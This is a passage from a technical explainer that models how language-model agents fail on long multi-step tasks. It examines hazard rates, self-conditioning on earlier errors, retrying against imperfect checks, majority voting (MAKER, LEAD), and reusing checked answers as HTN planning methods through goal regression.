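*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which a long task is about as hard as its hardest subtask. The task gets *n*_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each subtask, and the model gets *n*_M random numbers from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest, which happens with probability *n*_M/(*n*_M + *n*_T). Ord replied that a series of subtasks of varying difficulty would be more natural, and that he regarded his own model as a first approximation for others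 to improve on.

The three formulas agree at an agent's half-life but not elsewhere:

| Task length, relative to the half-life | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (*k* = 0.6) | Hardest subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The predictions differ most at high success rates. According to Ord, the falling-rate formula predicts a task length for 99% success that is one-twentieth of the length METR's own curve predicts, and we can't tell from the data which is right.

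The hazard rate can fall even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing easy and hard tasks produces this pattern. The agent fails early on the hard tasks, so most of the runs still going are on easy ones.

The same thing happens if a developer averages a planner's error rate over different domains. Suppose the model gets 1% of answers wrong in one domain and 20% in another, and every plan needs ten answers. The average error rate is 10.5%, which suggests that 33% of plans succeed. The real figure is 51%, the average of 90% in the easy domain and 11% in the hard one. The average error rate is misleading about both domains, so it is better to measure each one separately.

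METR's tasks also differ from a batch of similar queries. METR doesn't count solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because somebody could easily divide up the work. Ten plane legs are more like one short task done ten times. A constant error rate is more plausible for the plane legs than for a software project where each step depends on the last.

### Models that see their own mistakes

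Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied what happens when a model carries out many simple steps in one conversation. (The paper first appeared in September 2025, and they later revised it.) They begin with the same formula but use *p* for the step accuracy, the chance that a step is right. If *H* is the number of steps a model can complete with success rate *s*, then *s* = *p*ᴴ, so

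*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

A model with 99% accuracy on each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement that looks trivial on a test of single steps can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long. These figures assume that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

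In one test, each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Five of the seven models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

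They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, so that they could control how many were wrong. Two separate effects appeared at turn 100:

- With a fully correct history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so a long conversation is harmful in itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters hardly had this problem.
- The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models weren't immune to it.

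A likely cause is that language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning can't lower the chance of a perfect run, though, because the model has no earlier mistakes to see in such a run. Each *h*ᵢ in the general formula is already conditional on all earlier answers being right. Self-conditioning matters when the task tolerates a few errors, or when the model has to recover from one.

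Thinking models, which reason at length before answering, largely avoided the effect. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training rewards these models for getting the task right and because their earlier reasoning isn't kept in the conversation. The models' reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

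Thinking also greatly increased how much a model could do in one answer. When the models had to add up a list of words at once, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, and current ones can probably do more.

The result also depends on how hard each step is. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models from the same Qwen3 family kept a written counter accurately under conditions where the running total had failed. Updating the counter meant adding 1, while updating the total took a lookup and a two-digit addition.

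*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports both effects in a similar experiment with long answers, where errors in the earlier text and the length of that text each made later errors more likely. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports an extreme case in small models. After a failed tool call and its error message appeared in the transcript, the models repeated the exact call in 19% of cases, although they had never chosen it before. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the text, regardless of the error message's wording.

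Earlier mistakes in a conversation may still affect newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) inserted wrong answers into the conversation before a spatial reasoning problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between accuracy on each problem with and without two earlier mistakes was only 0.52. So the mistakes changed which problems it tended to solve, but the correlation alone doesn't show how much its overall accuracy fell.

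### Why separate queries help

ChatHTN avoids self-conditioning between decompositions because it starts every query afresh. The tenth query about a plane leg contains none of the model's previous nine answers. The planner also calculates the state, so the model doesn't have to track where everything is, as it must track the sum when keeping a running total. The model's input includes its own output only when it restates its prose answer.

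Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit by showing a model only its most recent turns, and the model ran longer before failing when it saw fewer of them. This works for a running total because the next sum depends only on the last one, and for ChatHTN because the state contains everything the operators need. *LEAD* (2026) reports that isolating each reasoning step matters more than shortening the context.

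Errors in separate queries aren't independent. The same model receives nearly the same prompt each time, so if it gets the rules for planes wrong in one answer, it will probably get them wrong in all ten. Earlier answers can also affect later ones by changing the state. If a correct but wasteful answer leaves both planes at ap2, the next query is harder because the plan has to bring one back first.

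### Agents that keep their history

Many agents work in one long conversation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last, and cites this as evidence of a rising hazard rate. But the first error usually came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered. Most steps in the last third therefore came after a mistake, so their accuracy can't show whether a first error becomes more likely as a run goes on.

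*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on recovery. Across pairs of successive errors, agents recovered from the second without help 56.8% of the time. The rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types.

Recovering from errors can greatly raise an agent's chance of success. If an agent corrects a share *c* of its errors before they do any damage, its chance of success becomes (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. With ten steps, an error rate of 10% and *c* = 0.568, this is 64%, compared with 35% without recovery. The true benefit is probably smaller, because an agent that recovers from one error can still fail due to another.

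The information needed to recover is often available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to review 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Since all these runs failed, they don't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

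### Do long tasks fail faster than the formula predicts?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, making 23,392 attempts in total with two versions of the agent. With the simpler version, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes of human work), 59.8% on medium ones (5 to 30 minutes), 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to 2 hours) and 52.1% on very long ones.

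One study concludes that success falls faster than the constant-rate formula predicts, because errors are positively correlated. As evidence, it compares the formula's predictions with the results of two of the weaker models, counting a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long ones, but the actual rate was 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, the formula predicts 29% on medium tasks, but the actual rate was 12.1%.

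Most of the other results suggest the opposite. The table below applies the same calculation to all ten models and averages the predictions. Khanal and colleagues give no multiple for very long tasks, so the calculation uses an assumed multiple of eight for them.

| Task length | Predicted average | Actual average | Models below their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (2 short tasks) | 62% | 59.8% | 6 of 10 |
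| Long (4 short tasks) | 46% | 50.5% | 2 of 10 |
| Very long (8 short tasks) | 29% | 52.1% | 0 of 10 |

The success rate falls slightly faster than predicted at first, then more slowly, and hardly changes between long and very long tasks. Even if a very long task counts as only four short ones, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. Mistral Nemo, one of the two examples of a fast decline, did better than predicted on long tasks.

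The theoretical argument also has a mistake. Khanal and colleagues say that positive correlation makes it less likely that every step succeeds. For two steps with the same error rate,

P(both right) = (1 − *p*)² + *C*,

where *C* is the covariance of the two errors, which is positive if they tend to occur together. So positive correlation raises the chance that both steps are right. With an error rate of 10%, the chance is 81% if the errors are independent and 90% if they always coincide.

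Human working time is a poor measure of the number of steps, so none of this shows that the hazard rate falls. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of similar length needs 15 to 25. Between short and very long tasks, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 90% to 44% in software but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. The data show that these models tend to do worse on longer tasks, but they don't establish the mathematical form of the decline.

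### Counting the decisions that matter

A more direct test measures success on single subtasks and then on chains of them. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this in *APIFlow-Bench* with 19 models that had to get information from simulated web services and change records there. The models passed 93% of single subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates for the subtasks in each chain of 20 subtasks predicts that about 41% of chains succeed, but the models passed 74%. These figures leave out chains that no model ever passed. Including them would lower the overall rate to 61%.

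Part of the gap comes from how the chains work. Each subtask run on its own requires a correct final answer, while a chain of 20 requires only one at the end. This matters because 77% of failed runs put all the records into the right state and went wrong only in reporting the result. It also matters that few of the subtasks depend on each other, and successful runs typically needed just 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. Such a chain therefore has well under 20 chances to fail, so a formula that uses 20 overestimates the risk of failure.

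Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a related argument about text. A common claim is that if each token (a word or part of a word) has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers are right, and long answers are hopeless. They reply that most tokens are easy because grammar and the preceding text practically determine them. Only a few key tokens carry real risk, such as a factual claim or a logical connection. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, then

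P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *e*_key and *e*_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. With nine key tokens out of 100, an error rate of 1% on those and almost none on the others, 91% of answers would be right.

How success declines then depends on how *k* grows with *n*. If the number of key decisions stays fixed as the text gets longer, reliability levels off. If *k* grows in proportion to *n*, success still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues think *k* usually grows more slowly than *n*, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities together on one benchmark.

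Their hopeful version of the argument fails for the running total, because every step is a key decision and one wrong lookup makes every later total wrong. It works well within a single answer from the delivery planner. The main decision in the three steps for a plane leg is which plane to use, and most of the rest follows from it. A longer answer isn't much riskier if it contains no more choices than a short one.

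It helps less across answers. ChatHTN asks the model to choose a plane again for each package, so the number of key decisions grows with the number of packages. Ten plane legs still give the model ten chances to choose the wrong plane.

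## Retrying and voting

Extra queries can also lower the risk of failure if the planner uses them to attempt the same task again. To choose among the answers, it can retry until one passes a check, or take a vote if no check is available.

### Retrying with a sound check

Suppose a sound check tests each answer, and the planner may query the model up to *R* times about one task. If the attempts are independent and each is wrong with probability *p*, they all fail with probability *p*ᴿ. The chance of completing a plan that needs *n* answers then rises from (1 − *p*)ⁿ to

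(1 − *p*ᴿ)ⁿ.

With ten plane legs and an error rate of 10%, the planner succeeds 35% of the time with one attempt per leg, 90% with two and 99% with three. The extra cost is small because most legs need only one query. (If the check also rejects some right answers, the rejection rate takes the place of *p*.)

Rerunning the whole planner after a failure, as ChatHTN's designers did, takes more queries than retrying only the failed leg. If each run stops at its first wrong answer, up to five runs complete the ten-leg plan 88% of the time and take about 16 queries on average. Allowing two attempts per leg completes it 90% of the time and takes about 11. A restart discards the failed run's correct answers, so a single run has to get all ten legs right.

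Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, give a minimal example of the benefit of retrying subproblems separately. Suppose a task has two subproblems, and the model solves each half the time. If the model runs the whole task twice, the chance that at least one run solves both subproblems is 44%. If it attempts each subproblem twice separately, the chance of solving both is 56%.

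### Attempts that fail together

The formula *p*ᴿ is too optimistic if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the model always gets nine plane legs in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong. Its average error rate is 10%, but retrying never helps. More generally, the chance that all *R* attempts fail is the average of *p*ᴿ over the tasks, which is at least as large as the *R*th power of the average *p*. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that the two are equal only if every task is equally hard.

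*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model that averages a 27% success rate on a set of 128 competition maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured rates for the individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

Average accuracy on the first attempt doesn't show whether retries will help. Liu and colleagues gave a small DeepSeek model arithmetic problems in base 7, with 32 attempts at each. On three-digit additions, its success rate rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% after 32. On multiplications with seven or more digits, it stayed at zero. Anyone planning to rely on retries can test this by querying the model repeatedly on a sample of tasks and checking whether the failures are concentrated in a few of them.

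### When the check passes some wrong answers

Now suppose the check passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and *p* is still 10%. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- right and accepted: 90%
- wrong and accepted: 1%
- wrong and rejected: 9%

The accepted-answer error after one attempt is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1%. A second attempt happens only after a rejection, and its results have the same probabilities. So does a third. Retries produce more accepted answers, but the same share of them is wrong. In general, if *w* is the chance that an attempt is wrong and accepted, and ρ is the chance that the check rejects it, the accepted-answer error is

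α = *w*(1 + ρ + … + ρᴿ⁻¹) / (1 − ρᴿ) = *w*/(1 − ρ),

and *R* cancels out.

Ten accepted answers are all right with probability (1 − 0.011)¹⁰, or about 90%. No number of retries can raise the planner's success rate above that:

| Attempts allowed per step | Correct plan | Plan with an error | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 4.1% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 82.5% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 10.4% | 0.7% |
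| Unlimited | 89.5% | 10.5% | 0% |

Retrying is still well worth it here if a flawed plan does little harm. If a flawed plan is much worse than no plan, the figure in the second column matters more, and it more than doubles.

### How good the check has to be

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about a task of *N* steps. At each step, the system generates a result and checks it. It keeps the first result that passes and moves on. If it rejects *R* results in a row, it abandons the whole task. Suppose that whenever all the earlier results are right, the rejection rate is at most ρ and the accepted-answer error is at most α. Then

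P(all *N* steps succeed) ≥ [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

The factor 1 − ρᴿ is the chance that an answer passes within *R* attempts, and 1 − α is the chance that that answer is right. The proof multiplies these chances across the steps, assuming at each step that all earlier steps are right, so errors in different steps don't have to be independent. However, the attempts at any one step must be independent and equally likely to succeed, which rules out retries that tell the model what was wrong with its last answer.

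More retries bring ρᴿ close to zero but leave α alone. If the system may fail with probability at most δ, a finite number of retries can therefore guarantee this only if

α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*),

which is roughly δ/*N* when δ is small. Ten steps with 95% reliability need an accepted-answer error below 0.51%, so the check in the table isn't good enough. With the model wrong 10% of the time, the check may pass at most 4.6% of wrong answers. For 100 steps the limit is 0.46%. A check that passed 1% of wrong answers would do for ten steps, and three attempts per step would then give a success rate of 98%.

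The limit applies to the guarantee, so a system that can repair an accepted mistake later may do better. ChatHTN can do this to some extent by backtracking, and sometimes has to, for instance when an accepted answer uses up the fuel needed for a later flight. If a "right" answer is one that leaves the rest of the plan possible, α isn't zero even for a sound check.

Liu and colleagues also work through an example with 100 steps, in which the check rejects half of all attempts and at most 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the chance of success is at least 95.6%. The system must allow for up to 1,200 attempts, but each step takes fewer than two on average, so the average total is below 200.

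The cap on attempts also stops the system from retrying forever when an undetected wrong result has left it at a step where no answer passes.

The numbers in the 100-step example are hypothetical. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments don't directly test the guarantees. The experiments used pairs of unrelated maths problems, in which a wrong answer to one didn't prevent a right answer to the other, and the system carried on even when no answer met its selection rule. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but nobody has yet shown how closely a real planner meets them.

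### The same limit in programming

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated this limit earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They pointed out that a weak, cheap model can't match a strong one by retrying until its code passes some tests if the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than the weak model's accuracy among solutions that pass. Many people at the time hoped that this kind of retrying would be enough.

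They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each task comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Solutions that passed these tests were accepted, and a much larger set of tests then showed which of them were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

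Those models are now outdated, but Iyengar found the pattern again in October 2026 on the same two sets and on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong solution that was accepted a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

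The formula for α, in which the number of attempts cancels out, describes a single task. Across many tasks, retries can raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because they change which tasks those answers come from. Suppose the model answers half of its tasks correctly every time and the harder half correctly 20% of the time, with the same check as before. After one attempt per task, 6% of accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, 14% are wrong, because the planner eventually accepts an answer to every hard task as well. A planner therefore has more reason to doubt an answer accepted on the fifth attempt than one accepted on the first.

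### Checking the same answer several times

If α is too high, checking each answer more than once can lower it, provided the checks err independently. Suppose each check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. Requiring an answer to pass two checks then lets through one wrong answer in a hundred, and the error rate among accepted answers falls from 1.1% to 0.11%.

Repeating a language model's judgement can help, whereas repeating a simulation adds nothing. The help is limited because a convincing wrong answer tends to convince most judges. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 maths problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

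A majority vote among judges can even make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose a judge passes each right answer 80% of the time. For a third of the wrong answers, the pass rate is 70%, and for the rest it is zero. One call then passes 80% of right answers and 23% of wrong ones. A majority vote over many calls passes nearly all the right answers but also 33% of the wrong ones. With *p* at 10%, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 3.1% to 3.6%.

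Iyengar proves that this happens whenever voting raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers. Real judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Developers have to divide a budget between attempts and checks, and Iyengar's results suggest that they should run a small labelled trial before choosing the division. A method that did this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice in every setting. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one setting.

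### Voting when there is no check

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that has no check. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

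MAKER handles each move as follows:

1. It sends the model a query with the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asks for the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards the reply if it is too long or in the wrong format, and queries again.
3. Otherwise it counts the reply as a vote. It keeps collecting votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
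4. It adds the winning move to the solution and uses the winning position in the queries about the next move.

Let *p* again be the chance that a vote is wrong, and suppose that all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that puts the right answer *k* ahead contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives an equally long sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, whatever its length, so the right answer wins with probability

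1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ),

and all *N* steps are right with this probability raised to the power *N*. With an error rate of 10%, this gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Error rate per step | Ten steps all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 88% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 99% | 3.7 |

A sound check reached 99% with about 1.1 queries per step. Voting takes more queries because even a correct first answer needs other votes to confirm it.

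Requiring a lead one vote larger divides the error rate per step by roughly (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 9 here. A plan with nine times as many steps therefore needs only one more vote of lead, so *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 90% chance of an error-free run, ten steps need *k* = 3 and a million steps need *k* = 8. The total number of queries grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

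This works because each query covers a single step. When replies contain many steps, two replies rarely agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per query.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of single moves and estimated the cost of a full run with each. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and found that *k* = 3 would be enough. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

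The prompt supplied a simple strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, so the model never had to plan. The run shows that voting can make a model extremely reliable at following clear instructions, but ChatHTN has no instructions for the task, which is why it queries the model.

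Planning tasks also tend to have several right answers. If two planes are waiting at ap1, some replies will use `plane1` and others `plane2`, and MAKER would count these as competing answers. The vote would take longer than necessary unless the planner could recognise the two answers as equally good. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to group equivalent answers, which would add another source of error.

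### When the favourite answer is wrong

Voting selects the most common answer, so the right answer has to be more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With *k* = 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With *k* = 10, it wins less than 2% of the time, so a longer vote makes the mistake more likely. With a sound check, the same model would succeed 78% of the time with three attempts and over 99% with ten, because the right answer needs to appear only once.

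Bay and Yearick call this limit on voting the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value. The ceiling can be low. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the maths problems many times and got 98% of them right at least once, but a majority vote was right on only about 43%.

The result of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and six different wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer wins a large vote easily. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the right answer loses. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) proves that merging several wrong answers into one can never help the right answer win.

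### Evidence of shared errors in the million-move run

MAKER's formula assumes that every step has the same error rate. In the actual run, most steps had close to the same error rate, but some did not.

The system needed 18 votes on move 10,241. For the right answer to be exactly three ahead at that point, at least eight of the votes must have been wrong. Typically, about one reply in a thousand was wrong, so that many errors on one move would be practically impossible if all steps were equally hard.

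The published replies show that the model misread the prompt, which listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In both kinds of wrong reply, it took the first disk listed for the top one and so moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. It then wrote disk 13 at the beginning of that peg's list in one kind of reply and at the end in the other. MAKER counts the resulting position as part of the answer, so the votes for this illegal move were split between two candidates. A single candidate with all of those votes would have been a stronger rival to the right answer.

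Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. They expected no more than one or two in the whole run if the error rate was uniform. They found many more when they allowed long replies and used a program that repaired formatting mistakes.

Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of shared errors. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated the disk underneath the smallest one as free to move and found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one. It then went back and forth until it reached the length limit. Rejecting such replies hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare. It helped mainly because they were concentrated on particular moves, where they could have outvoted the right answer. To reduce shared errors further, Meyerson and colleagues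 suggest rewording the prompt between votes.

### Where one step per query fails

Checkers Jumping is a puzzle with *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row, which have to change places by sliding and jumping. It needs far fewer moves than the Towers of Hanoi: (*n* + 1)² − 1, or 195 for *n* = 13. In the tests described in *LEAD*, models again received the strategy and made one move per query. These are the success rates for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025:

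| Method | *n* = 11 | *n* = 12 | *n* = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move per query | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| With voting (*k* = 3) | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Voting failed because the errors were concentrated on a few moves. Most moves were almost always right, but from *n* = 12 on, o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time. These hard moves mattered more than the number of moves. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 96% of runs at *n* = 16 but in none at *n* = 15, where there was a move it got wrong more than half the time.

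The model usually chose the right move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. On the hardest moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one piece from a long row of identical red pieces. Because each query contained only the current position, later queries had no information that could reveal the missing piece. ChatHTN avoids this failure because its planner computes the new state in code.

The LEAD method gives the model a little more context when a move seems hard. It collects several independent answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. The method discards predictions that contradict the moves already made, and the rest vote on the next move. This helps because the model sometimes gets a hard move right when it starts from an earlier position.

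The improvement requires many more tokens. At *n* = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution with o4-mini, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. LEAD relies on disagreement to detect a hard move, so it can miss a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. For the largest puzzles, the number of initial answers had to increase to 70 to make false agreement less likely.

Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixed group of models might outvote each other's mistakes. Voting may work for slips such as a missing piece, but it works less well for mistaken beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question about the law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5%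 and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

The false rule that a plane can pick up a package anywhere in the same city is a mistake of this second kind. If several models share it, adding more votes will only confirm it, but a simulation will still reject the plan at the loading step.

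## Turning one checked answer into a reusable method

Retrying and voting both use extra queries on each task. When ten packages have to fly between the same two airports, the planner could instead keep the first answer that passes the check and reuse it for the other nine.

### Why storing exact answers isn't enough

Memoization, the simplest way to reuse an answer, stores the answer to an exact input and returns it when that input recurs. Michie (1968), in *“Memo” Functions and Machine Learning*, suggested this as a way for programs to become more efficient while they run. Popplestone (1998), in *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, summarises the proposal as giving each function a "rule part", which computes answers, and a "rote part", a table to which every computation adds an entry. In Michie's example, a factorial function stores up to 100 results for reuse.

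This works well for factorials because the input is a single number, but the input to ChatHTN's query is a task plus the entire state. An answer for `pck` doesn't match a query about `pck2`, and even the same task counts as a new input if a truck has moved.

The number of states is large even in small domains. One of the test domains below has three cities, each with two post offices, an airport and a truck, plus one plane that flies between the cities. Each of the four vehicles can be in three places, which gives 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. With five packages, each in one of nine places or four vehicles, there are 81 × 13⁵ states, or about 30 million. A table with one entry per query would almost never contain the current state.

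The planner could compare only the relevant facts, but it would need a way to identify them. For a plane leg, it would have to compare the plane's position but could ignore the trucks' positions.

Michie also had a wider idea, in which the rule part changes itself to agree better with the table. Popplestone remarks that data mining would count as memoization in this sense. Most people now use the narrower meaning.

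### From an answer to a method

In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (November 2025), ChatHTN learns a general method from each answer that passes the check. As soon as the verifier task succeeds, the planner does three things:

1. It works backwards through the actions to find what must hold at the start for them to achieve the task's effects. This is goal regression.
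2. It replaces the objects in the task, the starting conditions and the actions with variables.
3. It adds the result to the library as a method.

The next task of the same kind can use the method straight away, even within the same plan. Xu and Muñoz-Avila report that a query takes several seconds, while decomposing a task with a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

### Working backwards from the destination

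Suppose the facts in a set *g* must hold after an action *a*. Let pre(*a*) be the action's preconditions, add(*a*) the facts it makes true and del(*a*) the facts it makes false. If *a* is applicable in state *s*, the next state is (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), where the backslash means "without".

A fact holds in the next state if the action adds it, or if it held before and the action doesn't delete it. So every fact in *g* that *a* doesn't add must hold beforehand, along with the preconditions of *a*. This gives the regression rule

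*R*(*g*, *a*) = (*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*), provided that *a* deletes nothing in *g*.

*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and also requires that *a* add at least one fact in *g*, which excludes steps that contribute nothing.

For the plane leg, the operators say the following:

| Action | Must hold before | Makes true | Makes false |
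|---|---|---|---|
| loadPlane(plane1, pck, ap1) | at(pck, ap1), at(plane1, ap1) | in(pck, plane1) | at(pck, ap1) |
| fly(plane1, ap1, ap2) | at(plane1, ap1), airport(ap1), airport(ap2) | at(plane1, ap2) | at(plane1, ap1) |
| unloadPlane(plane1, pck, ap2) | in(pck, plane1), at(plane1, ap2) | at(pck, ap2) | in(pck, plane1) |

The task's only effect is at(pck, ap2), so regression starts there and takes the last action first:

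- **Before unloading.** Unloading adds at(pck, ap2), so that fact drops out and the action's preconditions take its place. The set is now in(pck, plane1) and at(plane1, ap2).
- **Before the flight.** Flying adds at(plane1, ap2) but has no effect on what is in the plane. The set is now in(pck, plane1), at(plane1, ap1), airport(ap1) and airport(ap2).
- **Before loading.** Loading adds in(pck, plane1). The set is now at(pck, ap1), at(plane1, ap1), airport(ap1) and airport(ap2).

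None of the three actions deletes a fact that is in the set at that point, so the rule applies each time. The resulting conditions are that the package and the plane must be at the same airport and the destination must be an airport, with no conditions on the trucks or the other packages.

(The formula printed in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* skips the last action and doesn't mention deletions. Taken literally, it would require the package to be at both airports at the start, so the method could never apply. This must be a slip, because the learned methods did save queries.)

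With variables in place of the objects, the stored method is:

- **Task:** planeTransport(*p*, *s*, *d*)
- **Preconditions:** at(*p*, *s*), at(*a*, *s*), airport(*s*), airport(*d*)
- **Subtasks:** loadPlane(*a*, *p*, *s*), fly(*a*, *s*, *d*), unloadPlane(*a*, *p*, *d*)

Suppose the next plane leg is planeTransport(pck2, ap2, ap1). `plane1` is at ap2 after its first flight, so the preconditions hold with *p* = pck2, *s* = ap2, *d* = ap1 and *a* = plane1. The planner gets its three actions without a query. A memo table would not have helped, because the package, the direction and the state are all different.

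### Why one example is enough

*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes how a program can learn a general rule from one example if it can prove why that example works. Most machine learning needs many examples to find what they have in common.

In one of their cases, a red box stands on a blue end table, and the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one thing on another. It already has rules that a lighter object can safely stand on a heavier one, that an object's weight is its volume times its density, and that an end table weighs 5 by default. The box weighs 0.1, so the program can prove that the stack is safe. Regression through the proof then gives the general rule that anything whose volume times density is less than 5 can safely stand on an end table. The rule leaves out the colours because they aren't part of the proof.

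Mitchell and colleagues point out that some earlier programs only replaced constants with variables. That isn't enough here, because the limit of 5 on volume times density comes from combining several steps of the proof.

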